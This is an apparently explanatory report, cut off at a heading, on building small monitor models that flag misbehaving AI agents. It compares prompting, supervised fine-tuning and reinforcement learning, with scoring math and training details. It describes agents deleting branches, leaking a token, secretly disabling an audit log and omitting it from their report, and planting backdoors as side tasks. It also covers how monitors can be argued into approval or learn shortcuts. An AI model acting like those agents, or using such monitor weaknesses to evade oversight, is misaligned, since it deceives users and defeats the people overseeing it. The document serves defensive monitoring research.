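# Prompting, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for building small monitors

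## What a small monitor is and the three ways to build one

A monitor is a model that reads a record of another AI system's behaviour and returns a verdict, or a suspicion score, on whether that system misbehaved. The monitored system is often an agent, a language model that calls tools such as a command line, a browser or an e-mail account in a loop until its task is complete. Agents act faster than people can read, and they occasionally do things nobody asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misinterpreting an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

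A small monitor is a model with fewer than about 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers can build one in three ways. They can write instructions for an off-the-shelf model without changing its parameters, which gives a prompted monitor. They can train the model on transcripts labelled with the right answer, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Or they can have the model write its own answers and adjust it towards those that earn a reward, which is reinforcement learning (RL). The choice depends on each method's accuracy on familiar misbehaviour, its robustness to new kinds of attack, and the number of labelled transcripts it needs. A method that does well on familiar misbehaviour can still do badly on new attacks.

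### What a monitor reads and returns

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by three choices: which part of the transcript it sees, when it checks, and how it turns what it sees into a suspicion score.

Monitors differ in how much of the transcript they read. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) gave their monitors the user's request followed by the agent's messages and tool calls. The test set that Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built for *AutoMonitor-Bench* also includes the agent's written reasoning in some records. Anthropic removes the agent's prose and the output of its tools, so its monitor sees only user messages and tool calls. This prevents the agent from arguing the monitor into approval and keeps hostile text on web pages from reaching it. Adding the removed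 text back made the monitor worse on Anthropic's test set of overeager actions.

Another option is to show the monitor only selected passages. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) detects prompt injection, which means hiding malicious instructions in material that an agent will read. It first finds the few passages that most influenced the agent's latest action, then gives the monitor only those passages, along with the user's task, the action and a list of rules.

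A monitor can read a finished transcript or check each action before it runs. Checking first can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for the monitor's answer.

A monitor may return a single word, a number, a paragraph of reasoning or a quotation of the offending passage. A number is the most flexible, because the operator can choose a threshold and flag everything above it. A lower threshold catches more offending passages but also raises more false alarms.

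### Why developers want a small one

Monitors process a lot of text. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of internal coding transcripts in five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. OpenAI had to pay to process every transcript, though the monitor found nothing in almost all of them. A language model's computation per token (a word or piece of a word) grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters it uses, so a smaller model makes it affordable to monitor everything.

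A monitor's delay matters when the agent must wait for its decision. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) timed several prompted monitors that decide whether a tool call fits the user's task. Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, took a median of about half a second per check on one consumer graphics card, while GPT-4o-mini took a little over a second through OpenAI's cloud service. A 9-billion-parameter model took about two seconds when limited to 50 tokens and 0.3 seconds when limited to 10, and it caught almost the same share of attacks with both limits. Answer length can therefore affect delay more than model size, which is a drawback for any method that produces long written reasoning.

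Privacy is a third reason. Transcripts contain source code, customer records and passwords, and some organisations are not allowed to send them to an outside company. A small open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can run on the operator's own machines. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guard for agents in production, considered four such models of 3 to 30 billion parameters and weighed accuracy against delay. The guard's developers wanted to host the model themselves, partly for control over hardware and caching. A powerful model that watches copies of itself might also share their faults or cover for them, and a smaller or older model is less exposed to that risk.

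Large monitors remain in use where errors have serious consequences. Anthropic ran its auto mode monitor on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is not a small model, and has since turned auto mode on by default for several subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). To save money, the monitor works in two passes. The first gives a one-token yes or no, and only the actions it flags go to the second, which reasons in writing.

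### One transcript through the three methods

In each of Martin and Roger's transcripts, an agent completes a coding task, either faithfully or along with a side task nobody requested. In an invented example of the second kind, for which the correct verdict is "bad", a user asks an agent to fix a failing test in a billing program. The agent corrects a rounding error and runs the tests, which pass. It then runs a command that turns off the server's audit log. In its closing message, the agent reports that the test now passes but doesn't mention turning off the log.

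#### Prompting

A prompted monitor receives instructions, then the transcript. In their instructions, Martin and Roger list three kinds of behaviour to flag: side tasks, sabotage, and attempts to escape oversight. They also tell the monitor to look mainly for gaps between what the user requested and what the agent did, and between what the agent did and what it reported. The billing transcript contains both gaps. Martin and Roger end the instructions by asking for "1" if the transcript matches the criteria and "0" if it does not.

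The score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to those two tokens:

$$s = \frac{P(1)}{P(1)+P(0)}$$

Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.2 and "0" a probability of 0.8. The score is 0.2, so with a threshold of 0.5 the monitor labels the transcript harmless. Without changing the weights, the developer can rewrite the instructions, add a few solved examples, or ask the model to reason before it answers. In Martin and Roger's reasoning format, the model reasons about the case and then writes a score from 0 to 100, because after a page of reasoning the probability of the last token no longer reflects the model's confidence. Yang and colleagues compared a prompt that asks only for a verdict with one that also requires a quotation as evidence.

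#### Supervised fine-tuning

In label SFT the developer supplies the same instructions and transcript, written $x$, and a target $y$, which here is the single token "1". Training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the target, and the average runs over the labelled set $D$. For the billing transcript the loss starts at −log 0.2, or about 1.61 with natural logarithms. If training lifts the probability of "1" to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. The transcript itself adds nothing to the loss, because the model is learning to judge transcripts and has no need to write them.

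Rationale SFT uses the same formula with a longer target, such as "The user wanted a failing test repaired. The agent repaired it, then switched off the audit log, which the task did not require, and did not report the change. Verdict 1." The target's probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so the loss is a sum over about forty tokens, only one of which is the verdict.

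Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of training methods, note that developers typically prompt a larger model to write the demonstrations that teach a smaller one to reason step by step. Rationale SFT therefore draws on whatever the larger model knows about misbehaviour as well as on the labels, but it also brings in that model's mistakes. A developer can discard every rationale that ends in the wrong verdict, but this doesn't remove bad arguments for the right verdict.

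#### Reinforcement learning

RL needs the label but no target text. The monitor writes several answers of its own to the billing transcript, each one a rollout, and a reward function $r$ scores them. Training raises the expected reward:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

In SFT the developer fixes $y$ in advance, but in RL the current model samples it, so the training data changes as the model changes. Many RL recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

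Martin and Roger sampled eight rollouts per transcript and gave a reward of 1 when the score fell on the correct side of 50, and 0 otherwise. If three of the eight rollouts on the billing transcript mention the audit log and score it above 50, while the other five focus on the rounding fix and score it below 50, the average reward is 0.375. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL method, subtracts this group average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The three correct rollouts get +1.29 and the five wrong ones get −0.77. The update then makes the text of the correct rollouts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. Martin and Roger used a different algorithm, CISPO, but also compared rollouts within each group. When all eight rollouts get the same reward, the differences are zero and the transcript adds nothing to the update,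 so they dropped such groups.

A reward of this kind depends only on the final score, so a rollout that reached 80 because it wrongly flagged the rounding fix as sabotage would get the same reward as one that flagged the disabled log. Developers can also reward the monitor for identifying the right passage. Wang and colleagues trained their monitor with GRPO on 20,000 examples, using a reward that depended both on the verdict and on how closely the monitor reproduced the injected instruction, measured by BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences. This gives some protection against lucky guesses, but it requires data that marks the offending passage as well as a yes-or-no label.

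Both kinds of training can be done cheaply with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices beside them.

### Mixed recipes

The three methods rarely occur in pure form. A "prompted" monitor usually runs on a chat model that its maker has already put through general SFT and RL, and a trained monitor still receives written instructions. "RL" in a paper's title often means SFT followed by RL. Jiang and colleagues describe this sequence as the usual practice, and *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) calls it the standard pipeline for reasoning models. The SFT stage, known as a warm start, gives the model a usable format and some initial skill, so that at least a few rollouts earn a reward. This stage is normally rationale SFT, though Martin and Roger tried a warm start with single-token labels, which contain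 no reasoning.

When a monitor is trained with SFT and then RL, any gain over the off-the-shelf model is the combined effect of both stages. To isolate RL's contribution, we need the model's score after SFT but before RL, and ideally also the score of a model trained with RL alone.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is easy to confuse with RL. It learns from fixed pairs of answers to the same input, one better and one worse. For the billing transcript, the better answer might describe the disabled log and end in "1", and the worse might praise the rounding fix and end in "0". Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, compared with the starting model. DPO samples no new rollouts during training, so if the monitor develops a new kind of error, the pairs will not contain it. Jiang and colleagues reserve the word RL for methods that keep sampling from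 the current model, and this report does the same.

### How to score a monitor

Two error rates do most of the work. The miss rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor passes as harmless, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{bad cases passed}}{\text{all bad cases}} \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless cases flagged}}{\text{all harmless cases}}$$

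The catch rate, or recall, is one minus the miss rate. A monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero, so the miss rate and false-positive rate need to be read together. Anthropic's two-pass monitor shows the trade-off between them. The fast first pass flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff and missed 6.6% of known overeager actions. Adding the reasoning pass lowered the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The overeager test set had only 52 actions, so the true miss rate with both passes could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

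AUC is the area under the curve that plots the catch rate against the false-positive rate, so it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC is useful for comparing methods whose scores run on different scales, but it also includes performance at false-positive rates of 30% or 60%, where no operator would run a monitor. Martin and Roger therefore used a variant for their stronger classifiers that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. Pramod and colleagues report the catch rate at a false-positive rate below 10%. Two monitors with equal AUC can differ widely on either measure.

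The test cases matter as much as the metric. In-distribution cases come from the same sources as the training data and show the same kinds of behaviour. For a monitor trained on transcripts of coding agents tampering with logs, these are new transcripts of the same behaviour. A held-out attack type is a kind of misbehaviour, such as credential theft, that the experimenter kept out of training and used only for testing.

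Some cases fall between the two, and authors label them loosely. Martin and Roger trained on agent transcripts from two environments and tested on two others, keeping the same written definition of wrongdoing. Yang and colleagues asked whether training on misbehaviour that is easy to construct helps with subtler kinds. Jin and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for a card game in which the jack, queen and king count as 11, 12 and 13, after a model has trained with all three worth 10. All of these test generalisation, but they differ widely in how far the test is from the training data, so a good result on one is weak evidence about another.

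### Why rare misbehaviour produces false alarms

Suppose that 1 transcript in 1,000 is bad, and that a monitor catches 80% of bad transcripts at a 1% false-positive rate. Out of 100,000 transcripts, 100 are bad and the monitor flags 80 of them. Of the 99,900 harmless ones it flags 999. A reviewer therefore faces 1,079 alarms, of which 80 are real, or about 7%. In general, with a share $\pi$ of bad cases, a catch rate $c$ and a false-positive rate $f$,

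$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{c\,\pi}{c\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Improving the catch rate barely increases the share of alarms that are right. A monitor that caught all 100 bad transcripts at the same false-positive rate would be right in about 9% of its alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1%, with the catch rate still at 80%, would raise that share to about 44%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that the false-alarm rate also limits what software for detecting break-ins to computer networks can achieve. Small prompted monitors have the same problem. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, a 9-billion-parameter monitor caught over 95% of attacks but also blocked between a quarter and a third of harmless tool calls. If 1 call in 100 were an attack, fewer than 4% of its alarms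 would be right.

The true rate of bad transcripts may be lower than 1 in 1,000. OpenAI had about 1,000 moderate alerts among tens of millions of transcripts, which is fewer than 1 in 10,000. Alerts are not the same as misbehaviour, so this is only a rough indication of how rare misbehaviour is. If 1 in 10,000 transcripts were bad, under 1% of the example monitor's alarms would be correct.

Some familiar scores, such as F1, mislead for the same reason. F1 combines the catch rate with the share of alarms that are right, so it changes with the mix of cases in the test set. The same monitor has an F1 of about 0.88 on a test set with equal numbers of bad and harmless transcripts, but about 0.14 when 1 transcript in 1,000 is bad. Pramod and colleagues leave F1 out for this reason. AUC and the two error rates do not depend on the mix, but working out a reviewer's workload from them also requires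 an estimate of how common misbehaviour is.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison of two methods requires monitors that are otherwise alike, beginning with the base model. If one monitor starts from a model with 4 billion parameters and another from a different model with 8 billion, the difference in scores could come from the method or the base model. Wang and colleagues compared their RL-trained monitor with detectors built on other models, which is a reasonable test of a whole system but cannot isolate what RL added.

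SFT and RL should train on the same transcripts, labelled with the same verdicts. Rationale SFT has extra help from the larger model that wrote the rationales, so a careful experimenter either gives the other methods comparable help or reports the advantage. Prompting also uses labels when a developer tests several prompts on labelled cases and keeps the best one.

Effort on the prompt is probably the condition experimenters neglect most easily, because the prompted monitor is usually the baseline and nobody gains by improving it. Anthropic's instructions contain more than twenty rules on what to block, a set of exceptions and a step-by-step procedure, while the monitors in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* received a few lines. A trained monitor that beats the short prompt may well lose to the long one on the same model. Trained monitors also read a prompt, so they should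 get the better instructions too.

Training with RL takes more compute than label SFT because RL generates several full answers for each transcript, while label SFT processes each transcript with a one-token target. In use, a monitor that reasons at length or averages several rollouts uses far more compute per check than one that outputs a single token. If the RL monitor reasons before its verdict and the SFT monitor does not, part of any performance gap comes from the reasoning. Testing each trained model with and without reasoning addresses this problem.

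Each monitor's threshold has to be fixed before testing, using separate validation transcripts and the same target false-positive rate for every monitor. Training changes scores. The billing transcript got 0.2 before SFT and 0.9 after, and harmless transcripts shift as well, so a shared cut-off of 0.5 can give one monitor a 1% false-positive rate and another 10%. Choosing thresholds on the test set makes every method look better than it is, especially the one with the least stable scores. The validation set also has to be large, because with 200 harmless transcripts, a 1% false-positive rate is based on only two of them.

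## What the training objectives predict

Label SFT and RL optimize different functions of the same weights, so we can derive some of the differences between the resulting monitors mathematically. The simplest case is a monitor trained on correct labels that returns a single token.

### When the monitor gives only a verdict

Let $p$ be the probability that the monitor assigns to the right label. Label SFT raises $\log p$. RL with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one raises the expected reward, which is just $p$. Both methods change the weights along a gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest, and a longer gradient means a bigger change. The chain rule of calculus relates the two:

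$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

For a single transcript, the SFT and RL gradients point in the same direction, but the RL gradient is $p$ times as long, where $p$ is the probability the monitor assigns to the correct label. On the billing transcript, where $p$ starts at 0.2, RL's first step is one fifth the size of SFT's. If $p$ were 0.01, it would be one hundredth. RL therefore learns least from the transcripts that the monitor gets most wrong.

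GRPO changes this weighting. Let $u$ be the monitor's log-odds for the right label, so that the label's probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The slope of this curve is $p(1-p)$, so plain RL pushes $u$ up with strength $p(1-p)$ and label SFT with strength $1-p$. GRPO divides plain RL's push by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for 0/1 rewards and a large group, so its push is also $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

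| Probability of the right label | Label SFT | Plain RL | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The numbers are comparable only within a column, because changing the learning rate rescales the whole column. SFT makes the largest updates where the monitor is most wrong. Plain RL makes updates about 25 times larger on a transcript the monitor gets right half the time than on one it gets right 1% of the time. With GRPO, they are about five times larger. GRPO's updates are as large on a transcript the monitor gets right 99% of the time as on one it gets right 1% of the time.

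Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that GRPO in effect maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the success rate. This curve is steepest when $p$ is near 0 or 1. With small groups, however, the push at low success rates is weaker than the table suggests. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated that at a 5% success rate, a group of eight rollouts gives only 54% of the push that a large group gives.

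The weighting can determine whether a model learns at all. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test on ImageNet, a standard image-classification task where the same network can be trained on either objective. Likelihood training improved steadily, while plain RL barely moved from its low starting success rate, even with many samples per image. A monitor chooses between two verdicts rather than ImageNet's thousand classes, so it starts with a fair chance of being right on most transcripts. Plain RL should therefore stall only on the transcripts the monitor gets confidently wrong.

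GRPO's division may matter less. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 problems, GRPO brought the hardest quarter to a 99% success rate, compared with 88% without the division. But each simulated problem had its own single adjustable number, so the simulation was far simpler than a language model. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports real training runs on school mathematics with a model of about 1 billion parameters. Removing both the division and a correction for answer length raised accuracy by 0.3 points with one random seed and 1.8 with the other, about as much as the seeds differed from each other.

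The order in which a method fixes errors affects the result for small monitors, because they often can't get every answer right and developers tend to stop training early. Davis and Recht point out that $p$, $\log p$ and $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ all reach their maximum when every answer is right, so a model flexible enough to get there would do so with any of them. SFT's emphasis on confident errors also makes it more sensitive to wrong labels. If the monitor gives a wrong label a probability near zero, SFT pushes towards that label at almost full strength, while RL barely pushes towards it.

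Even with unlimited training, SFT and RL would also teach the monitor to give different scores. Suppose that, among transcripts the monitor cannot tell apart, 70% are bad, and let $s$ be the probability it gives to "1". SFT maximises $0.7\log s + 0.3\log(1-s)$, which peaks at $s = 0.7$. RL maximises $0.7s + 0.3(1-s)$, which peaks at $s = 1$, as does the equivalent expression with GRPO's arcsine. The SFT score therefore matches the share of transcripts that are bad, while RL pushes the score to 1 for any group that is mostly bad. Under RL, a group that is 95% bad would get the same score as the 70% group, so an operator could not raise the threshold to flag only the 95% group. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar effect in mathematics, where GRPO and a simpler RL method pushed success rates on individual problems towards 0 or 1.

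### When the monitor reasons first

The case for RL depends mostly on reasoning. When a monitor writes before it answers, many different texts can lead to the right verdict, and $p$ is the sum of their probabilities:

$$p = \sum_{z \,\to\, \text{right verdict}} m_\theta(z \mid x)$$

Here $m_\theta(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the monitor writes the text $z$ after reading the transcript $x$. Label SFT sets no target for $z$, so it does not train the monitor to reason, though a developer can still prompt the monitor to do so.

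Rationale SFT raises the probability of one text in the sum, the one the teacher wrote. Jiang and colleagues make this precise by rewriting SFT as a form of RL whose reward is zero unless the model's answer matches the target exactly. Under that reward, a rollout that identifies the disabled audit log in different words from the teacher's gets zero reward. RL that rewards the verdict reinforces every text that leads to the right answer, so the monitor can learn checks it can carry out reliably, which may differ from those of a larger teacher.

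Rejection sampling is simpler and shares much of this advantage. The developer samples several answers from the monitor, discards those with the wrong verdict, and runs SFT on the rest. Davis and Recht show that this approximately performs gradient ascent on $\log p$, so it also gives more weight to hard cases than plain RL does. It trains only on correct answers, whereas GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely. An experiment that compares RL only with rationale SFT can't show whether any gain came from RL or just from letting the monitor use its own words.

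Every method that samples requires the monitor to be right sometimes before training begins, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. With two possible verdicts, this requirement is easily met, since even a monitor that understands nothing can guess correctly. The main objection is that a monitor can therefore reach the right verdict through bad reasoning.

Suppose that 20% of the rollouts on a transcript contain sound reasoning and always reach the right verdict, while the other 80% contain bad reasoning and end in a guess that is right half the time. Then 20% of all rollouts earn the reward through sound reasoning and 40% through luck, so only a third of the rewarded rollouts contain sound reasoning. On a mathematics problem with the same 20/80 split, where bad reasoning reaches the right answer 1% of the time, that share would be 96%. RL's successes in mathematics are therefore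 weaker evidence that RL will work for monitors than they appear to be.

Lucky guesses alone don't stop training from favouring sound reasoning over many transcripts. In the example, sound reasoning earns an average reward of 1 and guessing earns 0.5, so training favours sound reasoning half as strongly as it would if guesses always failed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) also argues that training favours sound reasoning when the reward depends only on the final answer.

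The main danger is that a monitor learns bad reasoning that reliably gives the right answer. If every bad transcript in the training set involves a log file and no harmless one does, the rule "flag anything that involves a log file" earns full reward, and the reward doesn't favour a better rule. Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) describe a similar case in *Behavior Cue Reasoning*. They used RL to train an overseer to stop another model's reasoning once that model had reached its final answer. On mathematics problems, the overseer learned to predict where the other model would stop anyway and to stop it just before that point. This worked on reasoning that was going well but did much less to cut off reasoning that was making no progress. When they hid the reasoning and showed the overseer only the sequence of tentative answers and the number of lines between them, it could no longer use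 this shortcut.

So the objection weakens the case for RL but doesn't defeat it. Training on harmless transcripts that share surface features with bad ones makes shortcuts fail, and a reward like Wang and colleagues' helps against lucky guesses. A good teacher's rationale at least points to the right evidence.

### Groups that teach nothing

A GRPO group needs at least one right and one wrong rollout. If each of $G$ rollouts is right with probability $q$, all of them are right with probability $q^G$ and all wrong with probability $(1-q)^G$. The chance that the group gives a signal is therefore

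$$P(\text{signal}) = 1 - q^G - (1-q)^G$$

With eight rollouts, a transcript that the monitor gets right half the time gives a signal in about 99% of groups. This falls to about 34% at a success rate of 95% and about 8% at 99%. The formula is symmetric, so a transcript that the monitor gets right 1% of the time also gives a signal in only about 8% of groups. SFT also updates the model little on the 99% case, but its updates are largest on the 1% case. It also doesn't require generating eight answers to a transcript that may give no signal.

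These wasted groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to about 216,000 mathematics problems with known success rates for an 8-billion-parameter model. With eight rollouts, 44% of the problems gave no signal. With 64, 17% still gave none, because the model always solved or always failed 11% of the problems.

Monitors with the same overall accuracy can waste different numbers of groups. If a monitor has a 95% chance of being right on every transcript, a third of its groups give a signal, but if it is always right on 95% of transcripts and always wrong on the rest, none do. A monitor that flags everything is an extreme form of the second case. It is always right on bad transcripts and always wrong on harmless ones, so no group contains a better rollout for GRPO to reinforce.

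Under this formula, false alarms are especially hard to reduce through reinforcement learning, and they are the errors that a monitor of rare misbehaviour most needs to reduce. If a monitor has a 1% false-positive rate spread evenly over harmless transcripts, 8% of groups give a training signal, and that share falls to 0.8% when the false-positive rate reaches 0.1%. For the monitor to keep learning, a developer has to find harmless transcripts that it often gets wrong.

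Adding rollouts to each group helps slowly. At a success rate of 99%, each group needs 69 rollouts for half the groups to give a signal. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups that give no signal and samples replacements, so every group in an update contributes. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, DAPO was the fastest method per training step but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

### How rewards set the threshold

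A reward function also decides how suspicious a monitor should be before it flags. Suppose that, given everything in a transcript, the probability of misbehaviour is $b$. Let $M$ be the difference in reward between flagging and passing a bad transcript, and $A$ the difference between passing and flagging a harmless one. Flagging rather than passing then gains $M$ with probability $b$ and loses $A$ with probability $1-b$, so passing pays when

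$$b < \frac{A}{A+M}$$

With rewards of 1 and 0, $A$ and $M$ are both 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If a developer sets the reward for a miss to −8 and keeps the other rewards the same, $M$ becomes 9 and the threshold falls to 0.1. The monitor should then pass a transcript only if the chance of misbehaviour is under 10%.

With SFT, the operator can choose the threshold after training. RL builds the threshold into the verdict and tends to push scores to the extremes, which makes the threshold harder to change later. In results on security alerts such as those in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), an RL-trained model that closes more alerts about real attacks might therefore be worse at recognising attacks, or its reward might have trained it to close more alerts.

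The mix of training cases also shifts the threshold for flagging. If a piece of evidence is ten times as common in bad transcripts as in harmless ones, it makes misbehaviour 91% likely in a training set with equal numbers of each, so flagging earns more reward on average. Where 1 transcript in 1,000 is bad, the same evidence makes misbehaviour only 1% likely. A monitor trained by RL on balanced data will therefore flag far too readily for most deployments, unless the rewards correct for the difference.

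### Why GRPO can cancel a penalty

Correcting through the rewards can fail without any visible sign. All the rollouts in a group concern one transcript, which is either bad or harmless, so if the reward depends only on the verdict the group contains at most two reward values. Call them $r_1$ for a right verdict and $r_0$ for a wrong one, and let $\rho$ be the share of rollouts that are right. The group's average is $r_0 + \rho(r_1 - r_0)$ and its standard deviation is $(r_1 - r_0)\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. Subtracting the first and dividing by the second gives

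$$\text{right: } \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}} \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives these values for rewards of 1 and 0, but $r_1$ and $r_0$ cancel whatever they are. On the billing transcript, replacing the reward of 0 with −8 leaves the values at +1.29 and −0.77.

The developer who wanted a threshold of 0.1 therefore gets 0.5. Among transcripts that look alike, each bad one pushes the monitor towards flagging as strongly as each harmless one pushes it towards passing, so the monitor learns the verdict that is right for the majority, whatever the size of the penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this insensitivity to scale as a benefit of GRPO, and it is one when different prompts have rewards in different units. For a monitor, however, the penalty was meant to make misses and false alarms count differently,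 and GRPO removes that difference.

Adding a third reward value, such as −1 for rollouts that fail to give a readable verdict, makes the distances between the rewards affect the update. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) analyses a different problem, which arises with graded rewards, for recommendation lists. When the rewards in a group are nearly equal, dividing by their tiny standard deviation can turn a trivial difference into a full-sized update. A monitor whose reward includes a score for quoted evidence could have the same problem. If eight rollouts all gave the right verdict with almost identical quotations, the update could still push the monitor strongly towards one of them.

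The simplest fix is to skip the division, or to divide by the standard deviation over the whole batch, which contains both bad and harmless transcripts. Repeating bad transcripts in the training set also works, because it changes the number of pushes in each direction but not their size.

### Why one project used both methods

Cui and colleagues trained an efficiency overseer with RL and a safety overseer with SFT because, they say, the two tasks are structured differently. Both overseers started from Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode turned off. The efficiency overseer decides at each new tentative answer whether another model should continue or stop. Whether a decision was good depends on the whole series of decisions, so they used RL with a reward at the end, which was 1 for stopping at the answer the model would eventually have given, plus up to 0.2 for stopping early. The safety overseer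 watches a model move around a grid of hazards and labels each proposed move as safe or unsafe. The right label for one move doesn't depend on the labels given to earlier moves, so they treated the task as ordinary classification and used SFT, since they thought RL would only add noise.

This agrees with the calculation for verdict-only monitors. Most monitors of finished transcripts resemble the safety overseer in that they make one judgement, which has one known answer. But the argument doesn't apply to a monitor that reasons before giving its verdict, because its written steps are again a series with a reward only at the end.

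Neither choice produced strong results. On the version of the task with the clearest input, the safety overseer's F1 was 58% before training and 60% after 10 million training tokens, and ranged from 12% to 66% in between. Cui and colleagues suspect that the model could not do the classification without reasoning. In the efficiency task, the untrained model soon collapsed into always answering "continue" or always answering "stop", and they added a small reward for "continue" to prevent early stopping. They ran each training once and did not try the other method on either task, so they explained their choice of method but did not test it.

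### Predictions that experiments can test

Label SFT should do at least as well as RL when both monitors return only a verdict and train on the same transcripts. Its lead should be largest on the kinds of transcript that the untrained monitor got confidently wrong. An experimenter can check this by sorting test cases by the untrained monitor's score. If many labels are wrong, the lead would shrink or reverse.

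Any advantage from RL should appear when the monitor reasons before answering, and rejection sampling should capture part of it. The advantage should be smaller where a crude rule separates the training cases. Testing a monitor on harmless transcripts that trigger that rule would show whether it had learned the rule.

RL should improve a monitor most when the monitor starts out uncertain, and progress should slow as the share of mixed groups (sets of sampled answers that include both right and wrong ones) falls. A warm start could therefore help by producing the first right answers, or hurt by making the monitor so consistent that few groups are mixed. Logging the share of mixed groups during training would show which happened.

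RL should also improve accuracy at its built-in threshold more than it improves AUC or the catch rate at very low false-positive rates. Under standard GRPO with two reward values, making the penalty for a miss ten times larger should leave the false-positive rate roughly unchanged, but it should raise that rate if GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The formulas don't predict how a monitor will perform on held-out attack types, because every term in them is an average over the training transcripts. Two monitors with equal rewards in training can rely on different cues and so behave differently on a new attack. Whether RL tends to train monitors to use cues that carry over better is an empirical question. Results from other tasks, such as judging and mathematics, provide some indirect evidence.

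## A direct comparison on transcripts of AI agents

Martin and Roger used one set of labelled agent transcripts to train the same small model with label SFT, with RL, and with label SFT followed by RL. They published the results in May 2026 as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The model was Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model that can either answer immediately or reason first. This let them test the SFT monitor with reasoning on, so that an RL monitor would have no advantage merely from reasoning before it answers.

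### The transcripts

The transcripts come from *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as agents in ControlArena, an open-source toolkit that runs agents on real code in test environments. In some runs, the agent also had a harmful side task, and the monitor never sees that assignment. Martin and Roger took about 4,000 transcripts from four of the five environments, leaving out SHADE Arena because its transcripts are long.

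| Environment | Used for | Example of the user's task | Example of a side task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RogueEval | Training | Modify the code that runs a language model | Disable oversight logging |
| AgentDojo | Training | Transfer funds with banking tools | Leak account details |
| Infrastructure-as-Code | Testing | Add a storage bucket to a cloud account | Insert an administrator backdoor |
| BashBench | Testing | Extract error logs on the command line | Download and run a malicious script |

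The labels come from automatic checks, not from a model's opinion. For instance, if the side task was to sabotage a monitoring function, Storf and colleagues ran that function after the agent had finished to see how it behaved. They labelled a transcript as bad only when the check confirmed that the agent had completed the side task. They discarded runs in which the agent failed at its side task, which were about 49% of all runs with one. This makes the labels unusually clean, but it also means that the monitors were given no failed attempts, which an operator would presumably want to know about too.

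Half of the transcripts in the original collection are bad. This balance is convenient for training, but in deployment only one transcript in thousands might be bad.

Testing on two new environments is harder than testing on new transcripts from the old ones, since the tools, the tasks and the examples of wrongdoing all change. But the written definition of misbehaviour stays the same, and the same three agents appear in every environment in the original collection. A monitor could learn, for example, how GPT-5 tends to word its closing message after a side task, which would help in the test environments but not on an agent from another developer.

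### The RL recipe

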